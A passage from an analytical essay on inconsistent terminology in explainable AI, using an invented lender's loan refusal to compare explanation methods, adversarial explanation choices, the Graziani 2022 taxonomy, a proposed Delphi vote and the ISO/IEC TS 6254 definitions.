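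By this standard, the methods applied to the lender's formula do not disagree. The gradient shows what a small change would do, while the attribution shows how the applicant differs from the average. Engineers call both results "feature importance", so part of the disagreement problem is a mismatch of terms. Labelling each result with what it measures would help a data scientist, but a refused applicant usually gets a single unlabelled list.

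Requiring every lender to use the same explanation method would not produce the same reasons either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) kept the method fixed and compared explanations of different models across 24 datasets when the models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation between feature rankings was below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement. Explanations of models based on decision trees agreed much less with those of linear models than with each other.

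That figure depends on the chosen threshold, and it doesn't show that any of the explanations were wrong. Two models can reach the same decision in different ways, just as two loan officers can refuse the same person for different reasons. Both explanations may be accurate, but each describes only one model, so it would be a mistake to treat either as a fact about the applicant.

### Explanations from an opponent

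Freedom to choose among explanations matters most when the party choosing has something to gain. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial situations. A developer looking for a fault wants the most informative explanation, but a lender that expects a rejected applicant to contest the decision would prefer one that is hard to challenge.

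Bordt and colleagues argue that such a lender can pick from many plausible explanations, so it does not need to lie. With a common type of black-box model trained on German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. In an artificial dataset with two groups of people, changing the baseline from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all the responsibility from one feature to another, much as the third baseline did for the loan.

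People who receive these explanations have little chance of noticing a problem. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to identify breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels. The explanations of the useful model were hard to distinguish from those of the useless one. An accurate explanation can also mislead. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives the example of a car accident where the explanation shifts blame away from the AI system by leaving out the vehicle's delayed braking.

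Lenders may also be selective for a less sinister reason. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) gives a theoretical model of a bank that can advise refused applicants on how to qualify. Some people might use the advice to falsify their applications, so the bank may gain by advising only those whose details are hard to fake. The invented lender might likewise prefer to mention missed payments, which it can check with other lenders, instead of years at an address, which it may have to take on trust. Honest applicants would then lose useful advice.

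This work uses a theoretical model and experiments on existing datasets to show what a lender could do and why it might want to. It includes no observations of real lenders, so it remains conjecture that companies choose explanations to defeat complaints. If they do, the practice harms the applicants they refuse.

Clearer terms would help only if they were very specific. A definition of feature attribution as "each input's share of the responsibility for the result" would still allow any row of the baseline table, so it would also have to specify the baseline and the method. The EU's 2025 ruling narrows the choice of explanations by requiring them to describe the procedure actually applied, but a lender may still be able to choose among several true counterfactuals.

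Bordt and colleagues recommend that an outside examiner who can query a system should test it directly and ignore the explanations. Refused applicants rarely have that access. The researchers also expect inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. The loan example gives some reason to doubt this, because its misleading attribution describes a one-line formula. But if the lender also published the formula, an applicant or adviser could redo the calculation with another baseline.

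### Lawyers and engineers in the same room

The clearest first-hand account of wasted effort comes from *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023). About forty people met in Honolulu in July 2023 to discuss law and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The report describes how unnoticed differences in vocabulary hampered their work.

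One of these terms was "pre-training", which technologists use for an early, general-purpose phase of training a model. The legal scholars assumed it meant preparing the data before training began. If the two groups had drafted a rule on record-keeping during pre-training, the legal scholars might have expected a list of data sources, while the technologists might have supplied a log of the training process.

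Many technologists, in turn, took "harms" to mean bad outcomes in general, not realising that the word has a specific and important meaning in law. The participants reached a common understanding only through conversation, often after "many false starts".

"Privacy" caused less trouble, even though it is harder to define. Technologists' formal definitions leave out many of the interests that privacy law protects, and legal definitions are hard to turn into something a computer can calculate. But technologists and lawyers generally knew that they meant different things and read each other's work accordingly. The comparison suggests that people can cope with different meanings once they know about them.

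Participants on both sides lost time to the misunderstandings, and they and the organisers responded by writing a glossary. The report is direct but limited evidence. The people who described the misunderstandings were the ones who had them. They did not record how many hours they lost, and the confusion was over terms other than interpretability, explainability and transparency.

Sanchez and Yu (2026) call this problem "jargon collision" in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* and give the example of "bias". To a statistician, the word can mean that an estimate is systematically too high or too low, while to a regulator it suggests discrimination. If a regulator asked the lender's statistician whether its model was biased, the statistician might truthfully say no because the predicted repayment rates were correct on average. The regulator might then wrongly conclude that the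 model treated every district fairly.

As part of an evaluation framework, Sanchez and Yu propose that anyone evaluating an interpretation method should check whether the people involved understand its output in the same way. They do not measure how often misunderstandings occur.

### Credit for the wrong kind of interpretability

People can also expect a system with one kind of transparency to have the benefits of another kind. One of Balayn and colleagues' participants wrongly argued that making an AI system transparent necessarily makes its outputs fair. The lender could announce that it refuses almost everyone from one district, which would make the practice easier to challenge but no fairer.

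A similar mistake is possible in policy on the most advanced AI models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mostly uses "interpretability" to mean mechanistic interpretability. He wants researchers to be able to look inside a model and find problems such as deception before AI becomes much more powerful. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends an interpretability research programme under DARPA, the defence research agency, partly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

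An applicant who is refused a mortgage needs to know which facts counted against them and how to contest the decision. Amodei links this need to interpretability research when he writes that the opacity of AI models is a legal obstacle to using them for mortgage assessments, where decisions have to be explainable. He has a point, because a lender cannot give true reasons if it doesn't know them. Mechanistic research might show that a network relied on an applicant's district while the lender's letters cited missed payments.

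But someone would still have to turn that finding into a letter the applicant could use. A lender that uses a simple formula can write such a letter without any mechanistic research. Clear letters to loan applicants would not show whether an advanced model was deceiving its developers.

Governments could therefore fund mechanistic research and assume they had met the needs of people like the loan applicant, who would still lack a usable explanation. This is conjecture, and neither Amodei's essay nor the Action Plan is evidence that a government has made this mistake.

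### The size of the cost

It is hard to say how much time and money mismatched terms waste, or how many errors they cause, because the main studies only measure or describe things that could lead to these problems.

| Work | Kind of evidence | What it reports | Missing information about cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | First-hand account | False starts in discussions | Hours lost |
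| Balayn and colleagues | Interviews | Information that people discussed or needed | Money spent on tools that did not provide it |
| Krishna and colleagues | Interviews and experiments | Conflicts between explanations | Bad decisions that resulted |
| Sudjianto and Burakov | Simulation | A change in the main reason for a refusal | Applicants who acted on an unhelpful reason |
| Schneeberger and colleagues | Legal argument | Economic risk for providers | The amount at risk |

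In one real case, CK waited more than five years for the EU ruling. The wording caused only part of the delay, because the dispute also involved trade secrets and courts can be slow for other reasons.

To isolate the effect of mismatched terms, researchers could ask mixed teams of lawyers and engineers to write a specification for the same explanation, give only half the teams agreed definitions, and compare the time they took and the errors that remained. The test would also show whether definitions help more than telling each team that its members may mean different things by the same terms.

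### The case for vague words

Vague words may also have benefits. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer argued that people can cooperate without agreeing on the meaning of what they share. They studied a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century, where scientists depended on amateur collectors, trappers and administrators. A trapper might see a dead animal as something to sell, while a scientist saw it as evidence of how species adapt. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all the groups to recognise.

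Balayn and colleagues suggest that "explainability" and "transparency" are boundary objects in this sense. In their interviews, people with very different jobs could use these words to start discussing what they needed to know. If the researchers had opened with a precise question about feature attributions, many of the product managers and end users would probably have had little to say.

In the same study, most participants used "transparency", "explainability" or "accountability" with an assumed meaning, and distinguished the term from the other two only when an interviewer prompted them. Without the prompt, a conversation could have ended with the speakers only appearing to agree.

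The museum relied on strict instructions as well as flexible meanings. Its director told collectors exactly how to preserve each animal and record where and when they had found it. The collectors didn't have to share the scientists' theories, but they had to record the same details. Similarly, a lender's developers, lawyers and customer advisers can start with different ideas of explainability, but before anyone sends a letter to a refused applicant, they have to agree on the baseline, the method and what the applicant should be able to do with the explanation.

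Vague words are also safer among people who share an aim. The lawyers and engineers in Honolulu wanted to understand each other, so they corrected misunderstandings when they noticed them. A lender that benefits from an applicant's misunderstanding has no such reason to correct it.

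## A 2022 attempt at one taxonomy for eight disciplines

Graziani and colleagues published a taxonomy in 2022, the year before the lawyers and engineers in Honolulu wrote a glossary to address their misunderstandings. The taxonomy is more ambitious than the glossary and is meant to serve eight fields: law, ethics, cognitive psychology, machine learning, symbolic AI, sociology, labour rights and healthcare research. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit rules and symbols, as the early expert systems did.

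Mara Graziani, the lead author, told the magazine Computer Vision News (2022) that her team took on the work because technical researchers disagreed among themselves about interpretability, and because a lawyer writing the AI Act would use words that "don't interface very well with what we're doing". The team worked from published definitions, the origins of the words and a discussion among invited experts.

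### Sixteen papers and nine word histories

The team compared how sixteen machine-learning papers used "interpretable", "explainable", "transparent" and "intelligible". They left out taxonomies written for a single technique and did not claim to have found every paper.

The summaries show how widely the meaning of "transparency" varied. Tomsett and colleagues define it as the degree to which a system gives information about its inner workings and training data, so a lender could increase it by publishing a description of the data. Mittelstadt and colleagues call a model transparent only if a person can understand everything about how it works, so publishing that description would not be enough. Murdoch and colleagues use the word for a way of preparing a model's inputs that makes the model easier to analyse.

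Graziani and colleagues list eight papers that separate interpretability from explainability and six that equate them, and conclude that the distinction is more popular. They count Lipton among those who separate the words, but write in their introduction that he uses them interchangeably. Moving him to the other list would leave seven papers on each side, so the comparison is weak evidence that most researchers draw the distinction.

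The team also traced nine words to their roots, reasoning that a word's history helps people choose the right one. "Clue" once meant a ball of thread, like the one that led Theseus out of the Labyrinth. The Latin verb behind "interpret" could mean "translate", and the team made that sense the core of its definition. But the team's list of meanings for that verb also includes "explain", "expose" and "illustrate", which all appear in its list for the verb behind "explain" too. The Latin therefore gives little reason to separate "interpret" from "explain". It also can't show what a regulator means by either word now, since people use "clue" correctly without knowing about the thread.

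### The round table

The experts met online on 29 April 2021 at a public event supported by AI4Media, an EU-funded research project. The organisers invited 18 people from institutions in eight countries, two of them outside Europe. They chose people for their publications on interpretable AI, interest and availability, and made sure every discipline had at least one expert from outside the project. They say they did not select participants with the aim of steering the discussion towards an agreed result.

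Seven twelve-minute talks, each followed by three minutes for questions, gave the eight disciplines an hour and three-quarters in all. Five experts then answered questions from the audience, who could watch on YouTube and write in a live chat.

It is unclear how much of the definition came from this meeting. In MedGIFT's *Article on a global taxonomy of interpretable AI published in AI Review*, Graziani's research group announced the definition as an outcome of the debate. The paper derives it from a dictionary and from mathematical logic, and calls the round table a basis for the work. According to Computer Vision News, the team spent months on papers and definitions with colleagues from other fields, and comments from the journal helped formalise the definition further. These accounts are compatible, but the magazine also called the result a "newly agreed definition", and the paper reports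 no vote on the wording or record of who objected to it.

### A definition borrowed from logic

Graziani and colleagues call an AI system interpretable if somebody could translate its "working principles and outcomes" into language humans understand "without affecting the validity of the system".

The condition about validity comes from mathematical logic, through a 1953 book by Alfred Tarski and two colleagues. A formal theory is a set of statements, and those that follow from its axioms are its theorems. Logicians interpret a theory by translating its statements into the terms of another theory so that every theorem remains valid. In school geometry, for example, they can translate points into pairs of numbers and lines into equations. The theorem that exactly one line passes through any two points then becomes a true statement about numbers and equations.

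This defines exactly what it means for a translation to lose nothing. The definition is hard to apply to a neural network, which has no list of theorems to check, and Graziani and colleagues do not explain what the validity of an AI system is. Validity could mean that the system keeps working as before. Any letter to a loan applicant would then pass, even a false one, because a letter doesn't change the model. Validity could also mean that everything in the translation is true of the system. A stricter reading would require the translation to be complete enough for a reader to reproduce the system's outputs. This reading is closest to the original definition in logic, which requires every theorem to be preserved.

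### The loan refusal under the definition

The choice between these readings matters even for the invented lender's simple formula. The table shows how the two stricter readings apply to the four answers the lender could give.

| Answer | Is it true of the formula? | Can a reader reproduce the score of 54? | Can a reader score another applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula and pass mark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
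| Feature attribution | Yes, for the stated baseline | Yes, by subtracting 22 from the average applicant's 76 | Not from the shares alone |
| Counterfactual | Yes | No | No |
| General procedure | Yes | No | No |

All four answers preserve validity if it means truth, but only the formula does if it means completeness. The definition also requires both working principles and outcomes. The counterfactual concerns the outcome and reveals almost nothing about the principles, while the general procedure outlines the principles but gives only the fact of refusal as the outcome. A strict reader would therefore prefer the formula, but the EU's Court of Justice would probably not accept the formula alone as an explanation from the lender.

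A more basic problem for the applicant is that the definition counts a system as interpretable if a translation is possible, even if nobody has supplied one. The lender could publish its formula at any time, so its system is interpretable whichever letter it sends, or if it sends none. A law that required only "interpretable" systems in this sense would not entitle the applicant to any explanation.

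The definition also doesn't specify which humans must understand the translation. One of the sixteen papers, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) by Arrieta and colleagues, had argued that the reasons in an explanation depend completely on the audience, and that a definition of explainability must reflect this explicitly. The comparison's summary of that paper omits the audience. Elsewhere, Graziani and colleagues accept that one person may not understand what another does, and that people can adapt a translation to its receiver. They also hold that an explanation should not require training in how developers build AI systems. That would rule out much of what engineers write for each other, but it does not distinguish an accountant who can use the formula from an applicant who can't.

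The paper gives more specific advice in a table that rates families of techniques against seven properties, including interpretability, explainability and transparency. Simple models such as the lender's get a mark for all seven. Feature importance and counterfactuals get marks for explainability, transparency, accountability and auditability, but not for interpretability. None of the four local families in the table gets that mark, which contradicts the accompanying text, where Graziani and colleagues recommend local techniques for interpretability.

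The mark for transparency is also hard to understand. The taxonomy calls a system transparent if people know the role of its parts and can simulate its behaviour. An applicant who is told that two fewer missed payments would have been enough still cannot simulate the system's behaviour. A developer who used the paper to choose among the four letters would get a different answer from the definition, the text and the table.

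### When the translation is only approximate

Suppose the lender uses the neural network that refuses almost everyone from one district. Nobody can write out its calculation in a form an applicant could follow, so most explanations of it will be approximations. Graziani and colleagues allow for this by relaxing the definition "in some cases" to include approximations that maintain the system's validity "as much as possible".

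The 2022 paper describes a common approach, which is to approximate a complex model with a simpler one and measure fidelity, the proportion of cases in which the two agree. It sets no minimum fidelity. Suppose a neural network assesses 100 loan applications. It refuses 30 people with several missed payments and 10 who have perfect records but live in a particular district, and accepts the other 60. The rule "refuse anyone with several missed payments" would agree with the network in 90 cases, giving it a fidelity of 90%, but all ten errors concern the people whom the network treats worst, and the rule hides the reason for their refusal.

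The team knew of this danger. They cite research on "fairwashing", in which Aïvodji and colleagues derived fair-looking rules to represent an unfair model. They also compare explanations to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its content, and warn that several different interpretations can fit the same observations. In their discussion of ethics, they go further and conclude that interpretation "inevitably sacrifices meaning", because it either leaves out technical detail or includes more than most people can follow.

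That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a definition that lets nothing be lost. A strict validity condition excludes most explanations of neural networks, but a relaxed one excludes hardly any, because every approximation preserves something. Anyone applying the definition would have to add a minimum fidelity and specify which applicants to measure it on.

The relaxation also favours one side of an existing dispute. The taxonomy has three families of interpretable systems: those that produce explanations as one of their tasks, those simple enough to read directly, and those that somebody has explained after training. Rudin would not call the last family interpretable, so she could use the taxonomy only by giving up the distinction her argument depends on.

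The written reasoning of language models, or chain of thought, became common after the taxonomy appeared and is also hard to classify. It seems to belong with systems that explain themselves, since the model supplies the text. But a chain of thought that omits the branch manager's note would fail a strict validity condition, and the relaxed condition gives no way to decide whether it qualifies.

### Entries that the fields do not share

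The taxonomy is a table of seven terms. Each definition has a label showing which fields it applies to, and the label "global" means that the social and technical sciences share the definition.

| Term | Label | Definition, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Global | Translation of principles and outcomes that preserves validity |
| Interpretability | EU law | Meaningful information about the system's logic, significance and expected consequences |
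| Interpretability | Symbolic AI | Includes explanations in symbolic language |
| Interpretability | Sociology | A social relationship of trust between human and machine |
| Interpretability by design | Global | The system itself provides the translation |
| Post-hoc interpretability | Global | Further analysis explains the system without retraining it |
| Local interpretability | Technical | Analysis of the outcome for one input |
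| Global interpretability | Technical | Analysis of behaviour across one or more whole classes of inputs |
| Explainability | Global | The branch of research that generates explanations for complex AI |
| Transparency | Global | People know the role of the parts and can simulate the system |

The main term has a global definition and three exceptions that differ from it in important ways. The sociological exception requires winning trust, which a lender could do by sending an applicant a pleasant letter that gave a false reason. Work on symbolic AI includes software agents that explain themselves to other software agents. These explanations may be in a symbolic language that no person reads, so they would not meet the global definition's requirement of human-understandable language.

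The paper gives transparency only a global definition, but the rest of it shows that the fields do not share that definition. Graziani and colleagues use the example of a car. An engineer asked how transparent the car is thinks of pistons and how the parts combine into an engine, which is the sense the global definition uses. A legislator thinks of what drivers know about starting, stopping and steering it. Graziani and colleagues write in their conclusion that lawyers treat transparency as subjective, because it depends on what the receiver knows and understands, while technical researchers treat it as objective.

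The same lender can be transparent in one of these senses and not in the other. If it uses a formula that people can simulate but explains nothing further, an engineer would call the formula transparent, but the lender would probably not satisfy the GDPR. A neural network that nobody can simulate is opaque to the engineer, yet the lender might still satisfy the GDPR with a clear and accurate account of how it treated the applicant's data. The section on labour rights adds another purpose: transparency should help employees take part in decisions about their work and find out whether an algorithm discriminates against them.

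The table's legal entry defines interpretability in wording close to the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved". The paper's text uses the same phrase to explain what EU legislation means by "transparent", so a lawyer who looked up both terms would find the same legal duty under each. The regulation supports only the link to transparency, because it lists this information among what people need for "fair and transparent processing" of their data.

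"Explainability" also changes meaning. The earlier table of word origins defines it as showing which features or concepts a system used for a prediction, while the taxonomy entry defines it as a branch of research. Only the earlier definition would help someone draft a contract for an explainable credit model, because the later one doesn't describe a property of a model.

### What the panel could establish

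These faults matter less if the taxonomy is only a guide to how disciplines use the terms differently, which is partly how the team describe it. Their stated aim is "not to impose one taxonomy above another" but to make people aware of the different definitions and give researchers a common terminology that reduces misreading. A lawyer who learned from the table that sociologists connect interpretability with trust would avoid one misunderstanding, even if the global definition were useless.

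A small panel is adequate for that purpose, since one informed sociologist can show that a word has a meaning engineers had not considered. But the abstract makes a larger claim when it proposes a "highly needed" standard for communication between fields, and eighteen invited experts cannot establish that eight disciplines share a definition. The selection method also favoured people who had already published on interpretable AI. Healthcare professionals took part, but nobody represented the patients, employees and refused applicants who receive explanations.

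The team support the taxonomy with a medical case study of what each discipline would want from an AI system that advises doctors. They argue, for instance, that clinicians need to understand a system's principles because clinicians are legally accountable for the diagnosis. They also retell the case of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, an error doctors recognised because the model's inputs were in clinical terms. That case shows the value of readable inputs, but it happened years before the taxonomy existed and so provides no evidence for the new definitions.

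The paper includes no test of the taxonomy with its users. The team could have given lawyers, sociologists and engineers the same few systems, asked them which were interpretable and transparent under the definitions, and counted how often they agreed. Even two engineers might have disagreed, given the contradictions over counterfactuals and transparency.

The team also predicted how a shared taxonomy could influence the law. They noticed that the draft AI Act used "transparency" more narrowly than the expert guidelines behind it, and expected the Court of Justice to rely on other branches of science to fill such gaps. The closest case so far, CK's dispute over her phone contract, concerned the GDPR rather than the AI Act, and the Court relied mainly on the GDPR's wording and purpose.

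### A vote in place of a panel

In 2023, Schneeberger and colleagues proposed another way to find common definitions. They worried that legislators and standards bodies would settle the vocabulary with little input from scientists, and wanted researchers to agree on a lexicon so they could influence both groups more effectively. They suggested letting a much larger group judge existing definitions, rather than having a panel write its own.

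The organisers would first collect all the major definitions of terms such as "explanation", "explainability", "transparency" and "understandability" from the most influential articles or the most comprehensive reviews. The researchers who wrote those articles and the registered participants of several conferences on explainable AI and machine learning would then rate how precise, clear and comprehensive each definition was. The organisers would aggregate the ratings, return the results to the voters and perhaps repeat the process a few times. Schneeberger and colleagues liken this to the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see how the group answered and can then revise their answers.

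This has advantages over an invited panel. A reader could see how many people supported a definition and how much disagreement remained. The definitions would also compete with each other, whereas Graziani and colleagues compared sixteen papers and then added their own definition.

But the result would depend on who voted. Suppose 85 computer scientists and 15 lawyers rate the statement "a transparent model is one that a person can simulate" for clarity on a scale from 1 to 5. If every computer scientist gives it 5 and every lawyer gives it 2, the median is 5 and the average is 4.55. Both figures look like strong agreement, although every lawyer found the definition unclear. Further rounds could make the disagreement even harder to see if the lawyers moved towards the majority. Separate results for each discipline would reveal the split, but the proposal does not include them.

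The voters would also judge only the quality of the wording. A precise, clear and comprehensive definition can still describe something that is of no use to a refused applicant. Schneeberger and colleagues wanted a lexicon "from a scientific standpoint", so this is a limit of their aim more than a flaw in their method. Even after a successful vote, lawmakers would have known what explainable-AI researchers mean by transparency, but not whether the law should use the same definition.

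They planned to start the process at CD-MAKE, the machine-learning conference where they presented the paper. There seems to be no published report that the vote took place.

### Usage after the two papers

Neither paper seems to have received a detailed published critique, and there is little sign that either settled how people use the words. Most interviewees in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* still wanted common definitions, and in 2026 Zhong found the terminology inconsistent. *Position* (2026) draws on a literature survey and a questionnaire for researchers and practitioners. It names the lack of definitions as the main open challenge for explainable AI and finds no consensus even on what an explanation is.

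The questionnaire responses also suggest that definitions would solve only part of the problem. While 23.5% of respondents did not know which explanation method to choose and 26.5% were unsure how to set a method's parameters, 44.1% struggled to understand the results or explain them to end users. A better definition of "explanation" might help people choose a method, but it would not make the method's numerical output easier for a loan applicant to understand.

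The later keyword comparison by Zhang and colleagues resembles the collecting step of the voting procedure that Schneeberger and colleagues described, but nobody then asked the researchers which definitions they preferred. It covered definitions of "explanation", "explainable AI" and "explainability". Definitions of "explanation" concentrated on content, with words such as "justification" and "causality", while definitions of "explainable AI" covered a broader set of goals. The two had little in common beyond "help" and a few general words, and definitions of "explainability" drew on both.

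*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, reports that some researchers consider the search for definitions futile or even counterproductive, while others keep proposing explicit ones. It calls for someone to assess the merit of the existing proposals.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, instead takes its vocabulary from the *XAI Handbook* (2021) by Palacio and colleagues, another of the sixteen papers. Those terms distinguish the thing to be explained, the process of explaining it and the output of that process. For the refused loan, these could be the refusal, the calculation of a feature attribution and the resulting list of shares. A person then interprets the explanation by assigning meaning to it, for example by concluding that missed payments worry the lender. Interpretation is therefore something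 the applicant does, whereas Graziani and colleagues treat interpretability as a property that the lender's system has before the applicant opens the letter.

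## How international standards define the terms

Both usages appear in one international standard, TS 6254, a specification on explainability that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published jointly in September 2025. It defines an "interpretation" as the result of a person's understanding, but "intrinsic interpretability" as a property of a model (ISO/IEC, 2025). A definition in a standard is harder to ignore than one in a paper, because companies write standards into contracts and the EU gives some of them legal effect.

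### How a committee settles a word

ISO and IEC work through technical committees in which national standards bodies take part. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, circulates drafts for comment and revises them until they meet the approval criteria for their document type. TS 6254 is a Technical Specification, the type ISO uses for subjects still under technical development.

Each entry in a standard is short but relies on other entries. TS 6254 defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". To apply this to the invented lender, a reader has to look up "behaviour", which means any observable effect of a "decision process". A decision process is the steps and criteria a system uses to choose a "decision" from the possible "outcomes". The lender's outcomes are acceptance and refusal, its decision process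 is the weighted sum with the pass mark, and its decision about this applicant is the refusal.

The meanings of individual terms can change what the definition covers. "Behaviour" includes statistical patterns across all of a system's decisions as well as single decisions. If the lender used the neural network that refuses almost everyone from one district, an account of that pattern would explain the network's behaviour, even without mentioning this applicant.

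A committee can also take a definition from an earlier standard, noting any change of wording. TS 6254 takes its definition of transparency from ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary of 2022, but replaces "made available" with "communicated". A lender that put its formula on an obscure web page would make the formula available to applicants, but arguably would not communicate it to them.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law requires them. If the lender's purchase contract required a credit model to be "explainable as defined in TS 6254", the lender could hold the supplier to that definition. But the contract would also have to name the audience, because the definition doesn't specify one.

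### Explainability as the umbrella term

The introduction to TS 6254 describes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, where people discuss the same methods as explainability, interpretability or sometimes transparency. The committee chose explainability as the umbrella term and offers its list of methods to anyone who has to meet a regulatory requirement, whichever word the regulator used. An engineer could therefore consult the list about the AI Act's requirement that deployers be able to "interpret" an output.

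The committee explicitly leaves transparency out of explainability, whereas the preamble to the AI Act makes explainability a part of transparency. A provider who follows both documents has to remember how each one relates the two terms.

The phrase "a given human audience" adds the audience that the 2022 taxonomy's definition left out. Under TS 6254, the lender would need evidence about each group of readers before calling its formula explainable.

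The committee also gives reasons for treating audiences differently, using a loan applicant as one example. An explanation that refers to a system's internals is useful to a developer, who can change the system. An applicant may find the same explanation incomprehensible, and gets more from one that picks out facts they can understand and control. If the loan was refused, such an explanation would cite missed payments rather than the weights in the formula.

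The roles are unclear even here. The committee calls the loan applicant an "end user" of the AI system, although in EU law the lender uses the system and the applicant is a person affected by it. TS 6254 has a separate role called "AI subject", which seems to fit the applicant better.

### Explanations that need not give the real cause

TS 6254 allows an explanation for an end user to favour comprehension and control "over faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". Because the ISO/IEC definitions accept two kinds of reasons, they permit more than leaving technical detail out of a letter, although this passage may mean only that.

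A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification is information sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not it actually affected the system. An explanation can express either, whereas Miller kept justification separate from explanation.

Suppose the neural network refused the applicant because of their district, but the letter cites three missed payments. If three missed payments are enough reason to refuse, the letter gives a justification and so counts as an explanation under TS 6254. It would probably still fail under EU data protection law, because the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied".

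The standard does provide a term for checking such letters, "behavioural accuracy", which is how closely the decisions an explanation would lead to match those the system makes. Like the 2022 taxonomy's measure of fidelity, it has no required minimum, so an explanation that hides how the network treats one district could still score well.

### How the methods are sorted

The central taxonomy in TS 6254 classifies explanation methods by four groups of properties. The first two columns below come from the standard's contents list, and the third applies them to the refusal letter.

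| Group | Properties | A choice for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation need | Audience's expertise, activity, scope, completeness, depth, reasoning path, implicit or explicit explanation | Whether a layperson needs the reasons for one refusal or an account of the whole formula |
| Form | Numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based, interactive | Whether to send a sentence, a table of shares or a link to an online calculator |
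| Technical approach | Empirical analysis, post-hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, architecture- and task-driven methods | Whether to explain a neural network afterwards or use a readable formula |
| Technical constraint | Genericity, transparency requirements, display requirements | Whether the method works with the purchased model and the result fits in a letter |

The order is sensible because a developer working down this list would have to consider the audience before choosing a method.

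But the list may not be detailed enough to determine which reasons the applicant is given. None of its headings covers the baseline for a feature attribution, although changing the baseline alone removed missed payments from the lender's reasons. Two lenders could make the same choice in every row and still give the same applicant different reasons.

While TS 6254 was still a draft, Schneeberger and colleagues reported criticism that it did not compare how mature the methods were or discuss their known limitations, such as whether they reflect the actual decision process. The final version has an annex on concerns and limitations. In the draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025, the annex had headings on confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, information overload, security and privacy. Most of these concern how people react to explanations, which matters for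 a convincing but false letter, but none concerns whether a method represents the model correctly.

### The missing entry for interpretability

TS 6254 has "interpretability" in its title, but none of its thirty definitions is for that word alone. The title Schneeberger and colleagues gave in 2023 mentioned only explainability, and tracked changes in the March 2025 draft show the editors inserting "and interpretability". They did not change the definition of explainability. In the overview, the committee notes that some circles use "interpretability" for what the document calls explainability and give "explainability" another meaning, but it declines to make that distinction itself.

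Three related entries cover meanings that the word has elsewhere:

- **Intrinsic interpretability** belongs to a model whose structure or content holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible way. A note adds that access is not enough, and that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify.
- **Interpretation** is what a person gets from understanding a rationale or justification, either through an explanation or by direct observation.
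- **Simulatability**, Lipton's term, is people's ability to apply the criteria mentally and obtain the output.

The lender's formula probably has intrinsic interpretability. An accountant who reads it can form an interpretation without help, while the applicant may need a letter to do so. These entries let a writer describe this difference between the two readers without deciding which of them "interpretability" refers to. However, the entry for intrinsic interpretability does not specify an audience, so whether the formula is "intelligible" still depends on who reads it.

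The committee handled "black box" better, giving the term two entries, each with a label in the draft. The entry concerned with access defines a black box as a system from which people can obtain only outputs, and the entry concerned with explainability defines it as a system without intrinsic interpretability. The lender's one-line formula, if kept secret, would be a black box only in the first sense, while its neural network would be one only in the second if the lender published all the parameters. A standard can therefore record two meanings for one term, as long as it labels them.

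### How the definitions changed

The ISO/IEC (2022) vocabulary has headings for AI explainability and AI transparency but none for interpretability. It defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. TS 6254 defines explainability by what an audience can comprehend, and adds in a note that explainability methods may enable interpretations as well as produce explanations.

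This changes which systems qualify. A published formula is a doubtful case under the 2022 definition because it does not express anything about a particular refusal, but it can qualify under TS 6254 if the chosen audience can work with it. Conversely, if a program prints a sentence that most people understand but this applicant does not, the system could satisfy the 2022 definition without being explainable to the applicant.

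Between these two versions, the standards writers considered finer distinctions. Schneeberger and colleagues quote definitions of two kinds of explainability from discussions of the drafts. Explainability concerning policy was the ability to give stakeholders useful information beyond a system's results, including about its wider social and economic context. Explainability concerning algorithms was a system's ability to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior" in time for people to scrutinise it. Interpretability had its own definition, based on how easily a stakeholder could understand things such as the reasons for the system's behaviour.

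The final definition of explainability is closest to the draft definition of interpretability, since both depend on a person understanding the reasons. Someone who learned the terms from the drafts would now have to call much the same idea "explainability" instead of "interpretability".

The final definition also drops the requirement that the reasons be correct and timely, and no longer mentions how different inputs could lead to different outcomes, which a counterfactual would show. In the definition of transparency, the committee replaced "faithful" information with "appropriate" information. It may have thought that correctness was obvious or too hard to test, but the draft wording would have protected a refused applicant better.

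### A taxonomy of information

The second standard, ISO/IEC 12792, followed in November 2025. Its taxonomy classifies facts about AI systems, whereas Graziani and colleagues classified words. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the identical European edition, sorts the information someone might disclose into four levels: the system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets.

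A separate clause relates this information to stakeholders' objectives. For example, a customer may want to know whether a system suits their situation, while an auditor checks whether it meets its requirements. The table's headings come from the standard, but the items chosen for each reader are illustrative and based on the lender's neural network.

| Level | Lender's developer | Regulator | Refused applicant |
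|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Environmental disclosures | Societal context | Consumer needs |
| System | Expected inputs and outputs; runtime measurements | Risk management; verification and validation | Intended purposes; functional limitations |
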